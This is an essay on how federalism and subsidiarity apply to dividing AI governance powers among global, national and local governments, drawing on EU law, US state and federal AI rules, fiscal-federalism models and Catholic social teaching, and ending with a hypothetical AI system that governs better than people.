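# Federalism and subsidiarity in dividing AI governance powers between global, national and local government

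## Powers over AI and the levels of government that can hold them

Federalism is the division of governing power between a central government and regional ones, each with final authority over some matters. Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher level of government should act only when lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Political thinkers developed both ideas for older problems such as defence, trade and religion. Governments at every level have now started to act on AI at the same time.

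In September 2026 the commissioners of Palm Beach County, Florida, voted unanimously for a one-year halt on new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that AI companies use (Dorsainvil, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*, 2026). California regulates the companies that train the most capable models. The US Commerce Department controls who may use advanced American chips abroad, and the European Union has one AI law for its 27 member states.

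Dividing powers over AI means deciding which level of government should hold each power, by what test, and who settles disputes about the answer. These decisions shape policy outcomes. People disagree about how much growth to give up for safety, and Rubenstein (2025), in *Federalism & Algorithms*, argues that the division of powers determines whose view prevails and how fast governments can make or undo a policy.

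### Unitary states, federations and the European Union

In a unitary state, such as France, the central government can set up regional and local councils and give them wide powers, but its legislature can take those powers back. In a federation, such as the United States, Canada, Switzerland or Australia, the central and regional governments each hold powers that the other cannot remove alone, usually because a constitution protects the division and neither can amend it without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) adds that both levels govern citizens directly and that citizens elect both. The constitutional protection often does not cover local governments. An American city gets its powers from its state, which can take them back much as a unitary government can.

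A confederation is looser than a federation because its members can typically leave and can veto many decisions. Its common institutions have only the authority that members delegate to them. They give orders to member governments and seldom to citizens, and they have no tax base of their own. The American states formed a confederation until the constitution of 1787 replaced it. Its central government was too weak to enforce laws or secure trade between the states.

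The European Union fits none of these exactly. Like a confederation, it lets members leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020, and requires them all to agree before its founding treaties change. But EU regulations bind companies and individuals directly, EU citizens elect a parliament, and many EU laws pass over the objection of some members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the EU a hybrid, while noting that many scholars would count it as a confederation with several federal features. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2009), ruling on the treaty that gave the EU its present form, called it a *Staatenverbund*, an association that exercises public authority although its members remain sovereign. In the court's view, the member states control the EU's basic order, so the EU cannot enlarge its own powers.

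### Exclusive and shared competence

A competence is the legal power to act in a field. Under the rule of conferral, the EU has only the competences that its members gave it in the treaties, and the members keep all others.

In areas of exclusive competence, such as customs and trade policy, only the EU may legislate, unless it permits a member state to do so or the member state is carrying out an EU law. In areas of shared competence, both may legislate, but member states only to the extent that the EU has not. Under the treaty, a proposal alone does not stop member states from legislating. The European Commission, the EU's executive, overstates the restriction in its guide for the public, where it writes that they may act only if the EU has not already "proposed" laws.

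The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) lists the internal market, consumer protection, energy and the environment among the fields where the EU and its members share power. Research is unusual among these fields because the EU may run programmes without stopping its members from running their own. The EU has less power in education and industry, where it may support what members do but may not harmonise their rules, which means replacing differing rules with common ones.

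AI appears on none of these lists, and one AI system can fall under several headings. Software that marks exams is a product on the internal market, where competence is shared, but it is also part of schooling, where the EU can only support what its members do. An image-recognition model used by an intelligence service is a matter of national security, which the treaties leave to each member alone. So whether the EU may regulate a system often depends on which aspect of it the lawmaker focuses on.

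American law classifies powers differently but has a similar default where both levels may act. Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Rubenstein points out that the absence of a federal law cannot displace state law, so states may regulate AI unless Congress does.

In a federation, a court normally rules on disputes over which level of government holds a power. That court is usually a central institution itself, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its interpretations of the constitution often shift some power towards the centre. Who appoints its judges therefore also matters to how powers are divided.

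### Making rules, enforcing them, providing services and taxing

So far, "power" has mostly meant the power to make law. Governments also enforce rules on AI, tax it, and provide services in which they can choose to use it. One level of government doesn't have to hold all of these powers.

The EU's AI Act sets common rules for all members but divides enforcement between national and EU bodies. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, national authorities police the market for AI systems, while the AI Office, a part of the Commission, helps supervise both AI systems and the large models they are built on. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, treats centralisation and strength of enforcement as separate dimensions. This seems right, since a government can centralise a rule and still do little to inspect compliance. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026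 partly because of difficulties in setting up governance at national level, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Local governments also play a part in governing AI in countries where authority is formally central. In China, they carry out AI policy and experiment with it, as Wu (2025) describes in *Techno-Federalism*. Wu also argues that in both China and the United States, technology companies act as regulators alongside central and local government, which complicates any scheme that divides power only among governments.

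The power to provide services is easy to overlook. A school board that buys tutoring software, or a police chief who declines to buy face recognition, decides how local people encounter AI without regulating anyone. Governments can also supply computing power. California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

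The power to tax determines which government gains revenue when AI makes money. The EU is weak in this area because its member states levy corporate tax and it has no corporate tax of its own.

### From chips to use

Governments can restrict who buys the chips that AI systems need or rents time on them, and the US Commerce Department does both. In November 2026 it announced a rule aimed at companies that get round its export controls by renting computing power in third countries, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the department's phrase for AI). According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips under US control now need a licence if they go into a data centre that supplies "significant"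 computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

Data centres need land, so whoever controls zoning and building permits can stop them. On 9 November 2026, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to keep refusing data centre applications until the end of June 2027 (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026).

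The next stage is training, in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers by running it over huge amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one arithmetical step on numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. A government can use this total to choose which developers to regulate. California's law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips running without a pause would take nearly four months.

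The California law calls such a company a "frontier developer". The term ordinarily means a company that trains the most capable models of the day. The legal definition can stop matching that meaning as computing gets cheaper, so a state department must review it every year from 2027. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which can include models the public has not seen.

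When a developer releases a model to customers, a government can set conditions for putting it on its market. Most of the models that worry governments are general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The EU has had rules for these models since August 2025 and, according to the European Parliament's timeline, began general enforcement of the AI Act in August 2026.

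Then somebody puts the system to work. The person or body that does so, outside private life, is the deployer. Governments can forbid a deployer certain uses, and the list in the European Commission's *AI Act* has examples for all the usual cases:

- An employer in the EU may not use AI to read its workers' emotions.
- A school may not do this to its pupils either, and software that scores exams will come under stricter "high-risk" rules in December 2027.
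- A police force may not use AI to identify people in public spaces in real time from their faces or other bodily features, apart from narrow exceptions.

The EU makes AI rules for services that other governments provide, pay for and staff, such as city police forces and national school systems.

### One hiring algorithm

Suppose a company in California builds software that ranks job applicants. It sells the software in Europe, and an employer in New York City also uses it. Who should regulate the software?

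The software probably runs on a general-purpose model from a frontier developer, and California's law applies to that developer. It does not apply to the company selling the hiring software, which has not trained a model using anywhere near 10²⁶ operations. In the EU, that company is a "provider" because it puts an AI system on the market under its own name. From December 2027 it will have to meet the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which cover software that sorts CVs. None of these rules apply to the New York employer when it screens New Yorkers. It must follow federal and state anti-discrimination law, and a 2021 New York City law that forbids employers to use such tools without a recent bias audit.

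Each of these governments has a decent claim to its part, but for different reasons. A flaw in the underlying model affects customers everywhere, and it would be wasteful for every city to test the model again, so there is a case for testing at a high level of government, perhaps a very high one. There is a stronger case for a lower level when deciding whether an employer may reject applicants before a human has read their applications. That rule mostly affects people who look for work in that place, and voters in New York and Nebraska might reasonably disagree about it. To enforce the rules, an inspector needs the employer's records. A local office may be closer to them, but it may employ nobody who understands the software. These considerations don't help decide which government should tax the hiring company's profits.

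The question of who should regulate AI therefore has no single answer, even for one ordinary product. The rules that different governments make for it also interact. If EU rules lead the company to redesign its ranking method, it may well sell the new version in New York too, because maintaining two versions costs more. New Yorkers are then affected by a European decision. Economists call this a spillover, a harm or benefit of one jurisdiction's decision that falls on people outside it. If New York City's rule conflicts with a federal one, American courts can decide which prevails, but no court has authority over both sides in a conflict with a European rule.

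## When local rules do better than one central rule

Most economic arguments about which level of government should hold a power start from a result that the economist Wallace Oates published in 1972. The result concerns public services, but Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, says it can also help assign regulatory powers. A rule that makes employers audit their hiring software is like a public service in that it gives people some protection and somebody has to pay for it.

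### The decentralization theorem

The decentralization theorem, quoted in von Hagen's *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures* (2002), applies to services that cost central and local governments the same to supply and affect nobody outside the jurisdiction receiving them. Under the theorem, welfare is at least as high when each jurisdiction gets the efficient level of the service for its own residents as when all jurisdictions get any single level. A level is efficient if no change to it could make one resident better off without making another worse off.

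A town that already has the level that suits it best can't do better under a different one. A uniform level can therefore do as well as local levels in every town only if all the towns want the same level.

If all places want the same policy, local choice gains nothing, and any spillover or saving from scale is enough to favour a central rule. The case for local rules depends on differences in taste between places, because a city whose residents disagree about AI in schools still imposes one policy on all of them. Breton, in *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, doubts the common assumption that smaller governments have more like-minded citizens. He finds it hard to believe that the people of Toronto, with more than 120 ethnic groups, have more uniform tastes than those of Newfoundland.

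The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people might move to places whose policies they like. The evidence for this sorting is mixed. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) reports that people move towards places where pollution has fallen, but that one test of sorting found communities growing more alike over time. Presumably, few people will move to a town because of its rules on hiring software.

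When effects cross borders, a local government that counts only its own residents' benefits will provide too little. Agrawal and colleagues describe an old remedy, the matching grant, that leaves the decision with the local government. The central government pays part of what the local one spends, and a larger part where the spillover is larger. But the central government has to know how large the spillovers are, and von Hagen cites a 1988 analysis of US federal grants that found only a very weak link between grants and spillovers.

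Economies of scale create a similar trade-off. If one central office can test software for everyone for much less than fifty local offices would spend, the saving may outweigh the loss from ignoring local preferences.

The theorem also assumes that local governments will choose the efficient level, but a council that depends on one large employer may not. The comparison is therefore between well-run local governments and a rigid central one, and Oates treats the resulting advice as guidelines rather than firm principles.

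### A model with two regions

Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, restated the trade-off in a model small enough to work by hand. Two regions each buy some amount g of protection (hours spent auditing AI systems, say) at a price p per unit. Residents of region i value protection at mᵢ. A share k of that value comes from protection in the other region. At k = 0, audits elsewhere do nothing for them. At k = ½, the most the model allows, audits elsewhere matter as much as audits at home. The benefit grows with the natural logarithm of g, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Region 1's welfare is then

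m₁[(1 − k) ln g₁ + k ln g₂], minus what its residents pay.

Under local choice, each government buys protection until the last unit is worth exactly its price to its own residents. That unit is worth mᵢ(1 − k)/gᵢ to them, and setting this equal to p gives

gᵢ = mᵢ(1 − k)/p.

The factor (1 − k) appears because the government ignores the benefit to its neighbour. The larger the spillover, the less each region buys.

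Now suppose a central government sets the same g for both. It counts everybody's benefit, and since each region has the same protection at home and next door, k drops out. The last unit is worth (m₁ + m₂)/g to the two regions together and costs 2p, because both of them get it. So

g = (m₁ + m₂)/(2p).

Let m₁ = 3, m₂ = 1 and p = 1, with no spillovers. Under local choice, region 1 buys 3 units and region 2 buys 1. Region 1's welfare is 3 ln 3 − 3, or 0.30, and region 2's is ln 1 − 1, or −1, which makes −0.70 in total. Under the uniform rule both regions get 2 units and pay 2. Region 1's welfare falls to 0.08 because it wanted more protection, and region 2's falls to −1.31 because it is paying for protection it didn't much want. The total is −1.23. (These totals are negative only because they leave out residents' income, which is the same either way.)

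Spillovers reduce the advantage of local choice. At k = 0.2, the regions buy 2.4 and 0.8 units when they choose for themselves, and total welfare is −1.24, very slightly lower than under the uniform rule. Simpson's (2020) lecture slides on the model, *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, give the welfare formulas and show that total welfare under local choice keeps falling as k rises, while the total under the uniform rule does not change.

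The break-even point depends on how far tastes differ. With m₁ = 2.5 and m₂ = 1.5, the uniform rule does better once k passes about 0.15. The break-even point also depends on the cost of having two rules. At k = 0, local choice is ahead by 0.52, so if a second rulebook cost firms that operate in both regions more than that, the uniform rule would do better even without spillovers.

A planner who knew everyone's tastes would do better than either arrangement. At k = 0.2, the planner would give 2.6 units to region 1 and 1.4 to region 2, for a total of −1.04. Von Hagen suggests that the centre could require a minimum and leave local governments free to do more. If the minimum is 1.4 units, region 1 still buys 2.4, region 2 moves up from 0.8 to 1.4, and the total is −1.05, close to the planner's. Compared with local choice, region 1 gains 0.34 but region 2 loses 0.15, so region 2's voters have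 good reason to oppose the minimum unless region 1 shares the cost.

### A central government that can vary its rules

In practice, central governments often treat places differently. Breton cites Canada's federal fisheries policy, which has different objectives on the Atlantic and Pacific coasts, and officials such as French prefects, who adapt national policy to local conditions. In his view, Oates made central uniformity true by definition. Von Hagen notes that before 1989, West Germany's federal government defended the eastern parts of the country more heavily than the western parts.

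Oates gave a practical defence of the premise that central government treats every place the same in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (1999) and again in 2002. He argued that a central agency seldom knows what people in each place want, and that even if it did, political pressure for equal treatment would make it hard to give some places more than others. Both claims are plausible as tendencies, but they don't justify treating uniformity as a fixed feature of central government.

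Besley and Coate see politics as the more serious problem with central decisions. A central government that could vary its policy by region and cared about everyone equally would do better than local choice at any level of spillover, because it could copy the local decisions and then adjust them to account for benefits to neighbours. In practice, a legislature of regional representatives sets the policy, and all regions share the cost.

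Suppose each region's representative has an even chance of controlling the decision and cares only about home. With the numbers above and k = 0.2, region 1's representative would buy 4.8 units for region 1 and 1.2 for region 2. Region 2's would buy 1.6 for region 2 and 0.4 for region 1. Expected welfare is far below what either a uniform rule or local choice would give:

| Spillover k | Local choice | Uniform central rule | Self-interested legislature |
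|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.95 | −1.23 | −3.85 |
| 0.2 | −1.24 | −1.23 | −2.70 |
| 0.3 | −1.59 | −1.23 | −2.15 |
| 0.4 | −2.03 | −1.23 | −1.88 |
| 0.5 | −2.58 | −1.23 | −1.80 |

Local choice does better than this legislature until k reaches about 0.38. The legislature improves as spillovers grow because representatives then have a selfish reason to protect the other region. The figures for low k probably exaggerate the damage, since the logarithm assigns extremely low welfare to a region with almost no protection.

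A more cooperative legislature, in which representatives weigh each other's wishes, has a different weakness. Voters gain by electing someone who wants to spend more than they do, because the other region pays half. Agrawal and colleagues report that the resulting rule is nearly the same as before, with power staying local while spillovers are below some critical level and being centralised above it.

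This objection applies best to public spending. A national fund for AI tutors or public computing clusters could easily flow to the districts of powerful legislators. The objection applies less well to regulation, though exemptions for a favoured state's industries would have a similar effect. Von Hagen concludes more generally that the case for local power is stronger where citizens have less control over the central government.

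### What local officials know, and what differing rules cost

Hayek (1945) made an older and broader version of Oates's point about information. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* distinguishes scientific knowledge, which people can write down as general rules and give to experts, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Almost everyone has some of the second kind that nobody else has, and it's useful only if they have a say in the decisions that depend on it. For example, a teacher may know that half the class shares a phone with a parent in the evening. A national survey would probably miss this, but it strongly affects whether an AI tutor will help with homework.

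Hayek was arguing about economic planning, and his argument applies to local governments as well as national ones. If the teacher has the relevant knowledge, a city council that picks the software for every school ignores it, just as a national government would. The argument gives much less support to local control where the relevant knowledge is scientific. A model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon doesn't vary from place to place, and few people can assess it.

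Businesses usually object to local rules because of the cost. Suppose complying with an AI rule costs each developer $200,000 in legal work and paperwork, whatever its sales. Fifty different state rules would then cost a developer $10 million, fifty times as much as one national rule. A frontier developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of its revenue on compliance. A start-up with a good product and six employees would probably not sell outside its home state.

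However, these costs don't rise in proportion to the number of laws. If one state's rule is stricter than the others in every respect, a company can follow it everywhere, but contradictory rules or separate filings in each state multiply the work. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) report that American car makers found they could manage two emissions standards, California's and a national one, but no more. They argue that divergence alone is a weak reason for central rules, and that the industry must also sell in a truly national market where the savings from scale outweigh the benefits of local choice.

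When companies follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, some of the cost spills over to customers and shareholders elsewhere. Voters in the strict state may therefore choose too much protection. In Besley and Coate's model, local governments always choose too little because spillovers are always benefits. A real AI law can spread both safety and costs beyond the state that passes it, so economists can't say in general whether a state left to itself will be too lax or too strict.

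A single central rule has its own drawbacks. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame America's national regulators of nuclear power and medicines for slowing innovation far more than safety requires. A company can avoid one state's bad rule by selling in other states, but it can't avoid a bad national rule without leaving the country's market.

### AI tutors, hiring algorithms and frontier models

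The case for local control is strongest for AI tutoring in schools. Parents disagree about screens and about how much teaching software should do, and a district's choices mainly affect its own pupils. There is decent evidence that services follow local demand more closely when they are controlled locally. Agrawal and colleagues cite a Bolivian reform that gave local governments larger grants and more say over investment, and a Norwegian one that let them divide a fixed grant as they liked. After both reforms, spending more closely matched what local people needed or wanted. Neither study was about software, and spending can follow demand without pupils learning more.

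A national body should still pay for trials of tutoring systems, because one good trial is useful to every district. National government should also limit large gaps in schooling between rich and poor places, which many people dislike even when they live in neither. *Tobin Meets Oates*, a theoretical paper, models this kind of preference. Over a relevant range of such preferences, the most efficient of the systems it compares is one where central government provides a common minimum and local governments can add to it. For schools, this could mean a basic AI tutor for every pupil, with districts free to buy a better one and parents free to refuse both.

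Rules for hiring algorithms are harder to assign to one level of government because they combine different duties. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, put duties on both deployers and the developers who sell to them. As with the New York employer and its supplier, the criteria favour local rules on what employers may do and common rules on testing. A local duty to tell applicants that software ranked them also costs employers little. Remote work weakens the case for local rules because more applicants live elsewhere, and the local government has less reason to care about them.

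For safety rules on frontier models, both spillovers and scale favour a central rule. The limit of k = ½ arises because the model has only two regions. With fifty equal states and evenly spread benefits, 98% of the benefit of one state's safety rule goes to the other forty-nine, and a state government that ignored the benefit to other states would provide 2% of the efficient amount. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that developers have high fixed costs and sell much the same product everywhere, and that the federal government can attract technical experts more easily than states. They conclude that the case for federal rules is strongest for model development.

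Yet California, with about an eighth of the US population, has regulated frontier developers. A legislature may care about people outside its borders, or want to push the national government into acting, and the theory leaves out both motives. Earlier evidence also suggests that local governments neglect protection less than economists tend to fear. In the 1980s the Reagan administration gave some environmental powers to the states. Oates reports that the few studies of this period found no fall in spending on reducing pollution or in environmental quality.

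So a state rule can be better than no rule, while a national rule would be better still. The same reasoning also applies between countries, because a national government has little reason to consider how its rules benefit foreigners, which is part of the case for global limits on computing power.

### Measuring tastes, spillovers and costs

To apply the theorem properly to an AI power, one would need numbers for at least four things:

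- how much the average resident's preferences differ from one place to another
- what share of a rule's benefits and costs falls on outsiders
- how much a second, third or fiftieth version of the rule adds to companies' costs and to the cost of inspection
- how far the central government would really vary its rule, and in whose favour

After national Prohibition ended in 1933, each American state could set its own alcohol policy, and about half let counties or towns decide. Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee, in *Endogenous Policy Decentralization*, found that states whose residents had more varied preferences were more likely to leave the decision to local governments. This is evidence that governments behave roughly as decentralization theory implies, though it doesn't show whether anyone was better off.

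In *The Decentralization of Liquor Policies in Texas during the Post-Prohibition Era*, Arnold and Sieg (2023) estimated voters' preferences and the spillovers between places, and found both to be substantial. A county's ban on alcohol sales, for example, is less effective when a neighboring county allows them. In their model, letting local governments choose still brought notable gains, so a significant spillover isn't enough by itself to justify central control.

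Fu and Phillips-Robins apply similar criteria to AI by judgement, without estimating any of these quantities. That is reasonable for a first division of powers, but it helps much less with hiring algorithms, where the considerations conflict and the answer depends on how large each one is. Some of the evidence needed for estimates already exists. American states passed 107 laws directly concerning AI in 2024, according to an NYU Center on Tech Policy count that Fu and Phillips-Robins cite, and legislators' votes on such laws could be evidence of how opinion differs between districts. Auditors could find out what share of a company's applicants live outside its state, and software companies know what they spend on compliance, although they have a motive to exaggerate it.

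Preferences may be the hardest to determine. Texans in the 1930s had strong views on alcohol and long experience of it. But many people don't know that an algorithm has rejected them for a job, and what they want from the law could change quickly once they find out.

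## Subsidiarity as a principle of political morality

Subsidiarity rests on the idea that a smaller community has a claim to run its own affairs, and that anyone who wants to take them over must give it a reason. Economists instead judge a local rule by its results, so they no longer have a case for it once a national rule would serve people better.

### From Althusius to Leo XIV

Calvinist churches used an early version of subsidiarity. Political Theology's *Subsidiarity from below* describes a 1571 synod, or church assembly, at Emden. The synod ruled that no church had authority over another, and limited itself to matters that congregations and their regional meetings could not settle.

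Johannes Althusius, a Calvinist lawyer who later worked for the city of Emden, built a theory of the state on similar lines in *Politics Methodically Set Forth, and Illustrated with Sacred and Profane Examples* (1603). He defined politics as the art of associating people and started from the premise that nobody is self-sufficient. People form families and guilds by agreement, these combine into towns, and towns and villages combine into provinces and finally a state. In his chapter on *The Family*, Althusius calls the small private association primary because the larger ones cannot arise or last without it.

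Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli (2015) point out in *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* that a state built this way can do only what every member thinks is in its interest. They add that Althusius gave no clear standard for how an association must treat its own members.

The best-known statement of the principle comes from Pius XI (1931), in *Quadragesimo Anno*, an encyclical, or papal letter on Catholic teaching. Pius thought individualism had nearly wiped out the associations that once stood between the individual and the state, and that the state was overwhelmed by the tasks it had inherited from them. He called it "a grave evil and disturbance of right order" to give a larger body what smaller ones can do, though he accepted that large organisations must now do many things that small ones once did. He also expected restraint to leave the state with more strength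 for the work that only it can do.

Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli describe the encyclical as directed against fascism, but Pius is more guarded in the text itself. He discusses a new system, recognisably Mussolini's, in which the state gives approved unions a monopoly and forbids strikes. He lists its "obvious advantages", including the repression of socialist organisations, before reporting that some people fear the state is substituting itself for free activity. So even the principle's most famous advocate did not use it to condemn outright a state that was absorbing the unions.

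The idea also has secular sources, including German federalism and liberalism, according to Granat's *Subsidiarity as a Principle of EU Governance*. The book reports that drafters of the West German constitution avoided the word in 1948 partly because it might sound religious. Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union applies subsidiarity only to public bodies, while the Catholic version applies to society as a whole.

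The Holy See has since applied the principle to AI. Its 2025 document *Antiqua et Nova*, in a passage quoted in CAPP-USA's *Subsidiarity in the Age of AI*, gives responsibility for managing the technology wisely to "every level of society, guided by the principle of subsidiarity". That sentence does not specify which level should do what. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, was signed on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on industrial labour that Pius had built on. *The Catholic principle guiding popes through tech upheavals* (Scheirer, 2026) presents Leo as one of many popes who have drawn on subsidiarity to respond to technological change.

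### A ban, a duty and a burden of proof

People use the word "subsidiarity" for at least three claims:

- A larger body must not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves.
- A larger body must help smaller ones that cannot manage alone.
- Anyone who wants to move a power upwards has to show why.

An article on the website E-IR, drawing on the philosopher Andreas Føllesdal, calls the ban "negative" subsidiarity. "Positive" subsidiarity requires a higher level to act when lower ones cannot achieve something on their own. Pius had both in mind when he wrote that social activity should help the members of society and "never destroy and absorb them".

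Suppose a school district wants to choose its own AI tutor but employs nobody who can tell whether the software works. Subsidiarity's ban on higher authorities taking over what lower ones can do is not enough to protect the district, because the district can't do the whole job itself. If the education ministry also has a duty to help, it should first offer to test the software or train someone in the district, and leave the choice of tutor to the district. CAPP-USA, the American affiliate of a Vatican foundation, asks for this kind of help with AI, including money for local ethics boards and training for municipal officials. It concedes that local bodies without expertise may simply defer to higher authorities.

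The burden of proof is central to Føllesdal's account of subsidiarity. *Survey Article* (Føllesdal 1998) defines the principle as a direction to leave powers with lower-level units unless a central unit would be more efficient or effective. His later book *Subsidiarity* describes "a rebuttable presumption for the local". This presumption matters most when the evidence is thin or evenly balanced, as it often will be with a technology as new as AI, because the power then stays with the lower-level unit.

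Versions of the principle differ on what must be shown to justify centralising a power. Føllesdal's 1998 wording requires only that the centre would do better. But Da Silva and Weinstock write in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept* that most definitions protect any lower unit capable of dealing with the issue. If a city inspects hiring software adequately but a national office could do it slightly better, the city would lose that power under the 1998 wording but keep it under a capability test.

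A burden of proof can have force if a court enforces it. Since 1994, Germany's constitution has required the federal government to show that it needs to legislate in certain shared fields, for instance to keep living conditions equivalent across the country. Granat reports that the Constitutional Court found that several federal laws failed this test, including one on junior professors. A 2006 amendment restricted the test to fewer fields.

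The strength of the presumption also depends on the reason for having it. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli distinguish five traditions, which differ over whether a member unit can refuse central action:

| Tradition | Reason to keep power low | Can a member unit refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Althusius | Associations come first and form the state by agreement | Yes |
| American confederalists | Distant governments may become tyrannical | Yes, or only a large majority can overrule it |
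| Economic federalism | Those who benefit from a service should control it and pay for it | No |
| Catholic teaching | People develop through their own associations | No, and the centre may interpret the principle |
| Liberal contract theory | People have an interest in controlling institutions that shape their lives | It depends on the likely effects |

### Efficiency, devolution and states' rights

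Economic federalism differs from the other traditions because it does not value self-government for its own sake. If local and central control would produce equally good results, an economist has no reason to prefer either, while a believer in subsidiarity would leave the power with the locality. Føllesdal's 1998 definition, taken alone, is close to an efficiency test with a tie-breaking rule. A stronger presumption in favor of local control requires a reason from one of the other traditions.

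In devolution, a central government transfers power downwards and can usually take it back. It may devolve a task only to save money. If it leaves cities to audit police algorithms but gives them no funds or staff, it has devolved a power but failed in its duty to help them.

In American politics, states' rights are claims by state governments against the federal government. Subsidiarity also applies below the state level, so a state legislature that wanted to stop its cities from restricting face recognition would have to justify that to them, even if it had just invoked states' rights against Congress.

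### The argument and its weak points

The moral case for the presumption combines claims from several of these traditions:

1. Governments and associations matter because of what they do for individuals.
2. People have an interest in controlling the institutions that shape their values and options, even when others would run those institutions well.
3. Individuals have more control in smaller bodies, and people in similar circumstances better understand what needs to change.
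4. Smaller bodies wither when they lose their functions, and the state that takes over becomes overloaded.
5. Some aims are beyond smaller bodies, even with help.

Therefore a power should stay with a smaller body unless someone shows that this body can't achieve the aim well enough, even with help.

The case for subsidiarity depends mostly on the claim that people have an interest in control, because without it little remains to support the principle except efficiency. Smaller bodies do offer more control when they are villages, but this is less obviously true of a city of eight million, where one vote counts for almost nothing. Pius presents the decline of associations as historical fact but offers little evidence for it. Some liberals add that local politics teaches people to argue about the common good. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli accept this but note that other political rules might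 teach it equally well.

Even someone who accepts all five premises needs to know who decides that a lower level has failed. In *The inherently political nature of subsidiarity*, Burbidge (2017) sees an "essential contradiction" in the principle, which appeals to local bodies' ability to decide for themselves yet relies on a general theory of which level should decide. The centre judges its own case if it applies that theory, and hardly any localities will admit failure if they apply it themselves. Canada's Supreme Court has asked whether the provinces are unable to deal with a problem, and Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli report that the effect has been to justify more centralisation.

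Whoever defines the aim can largely determine which level of government should act. If a parliament's aim is "one set of AI rules for the whole country", no city can achieve it. If the aim is "fair treatment of job applicants", many cities might. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli quote the legal scholar Gareth Davies, who objected that the European version of subsidiarity treats the common goals as given and addresses only who should carry them out. An independent court could stop the centre from judging its own case, but that would help little if the court had to accept the centre's definition of the aim.

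The principle also leaves unclear which lower level should decide. Da Silva and Weinstock write of the authority "closest" to a decision or to the people it affects. For an AI tutor, this could be the parents, the school, the district or the nation. The people affected by a data centre include neighbours who live with its noise and customers who may be on another continent. Defenders of apartheid in South Africa badly abused this ambiguity, long appealing to the tradition that descends from Althusius. The government created "homelands" for black South Africans and presented them as self-governing communities, though their residents had not chosen the separation. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli doubt that subsidiarity should determine boundaries at all. That seems wise, but it leaves the principle dependent on existing borders, which may also be unjust.

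Local majorities can also oppress minorities, perhaps more easily than national ones. James Madison argued in 1787 that a smaller society contains fewer competing interests, so a majority forms more readily and can more easily "concert and execute their plans of oppression". A town might vote, for example, to have AI cameras follow people in its only immigrant neighbourhood. A follower of Althusius would find it hard to object, and so would someone who asks only whether the town is able to govern itself, since it is able to protect these residents but doesn't want to.

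Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli answer that subsidiarity must go all the way down to the individual. Local power is then justified only insofar as it serves individuals, and a central court may overrule the town to protect their rights. This is the best reply available, but it concedes to a distant body the power to decide what counts as a violation, and countries with good human rights records already ask why foreign judges should overrule their legislatures.

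### If an AI system governed better than people

Subsidiarity is hardest to defend when a higher level of government is better at everything. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution and gives it only a defined task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human governments keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must periodically decide whether to reauthorise it. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

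A test based only on effectiveness would not keep the system within these limits. If each task should go to whoever does it best, a system that does every task best should get them all. Rost's test is stricter because it requires proof that lower levels are incapable, but Rost expects a system this capable to meet it trivially for more and more tasks.

Rost's conclusion follows only if the standard for "well enough" rises with the best performance available. Otherwise, a city that runs its schools decently is still capable of running them, even if something else could run them better. In practice, the standard probably would rise. If an AI system could cut a city's road deaths from forty a year to ten, few voters would still consider forty acceptable.

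According to Rost, self-determination, which Føllesdal also treats as part of subsidiarity, gives those who value it a stronger reason to deny that tasks should always go to whoever does them best. Residents who run their own schools benefit partly from running them, and no outside governor can provide that benefit, however good its results. Better exam scores under an outside governor therefore can't show by themselves that the residents would be better off overall.

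This blocks the transfer, but at a cost. In the road example the cost is thirty lives a year, and some of those thirty people would gladly have given up their say in traffic policy. Let A be the value of the results under the AI system, T their value under the town, and S the value to residents of governing themselves. If these values can be weighed against each other, the town should keep the task as long as

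A − T < S.

As the system improves, A rises while S may stay the same, so self-government only delays the transfer of many tasks. Rost holds that superior capability cannot override self-determination, which makes the barrier to transfer permanent. Anyone who accepts this view must also accept any resulting loss, however large. The view is easier to defend for school curricula than for the timing of traffic lights.

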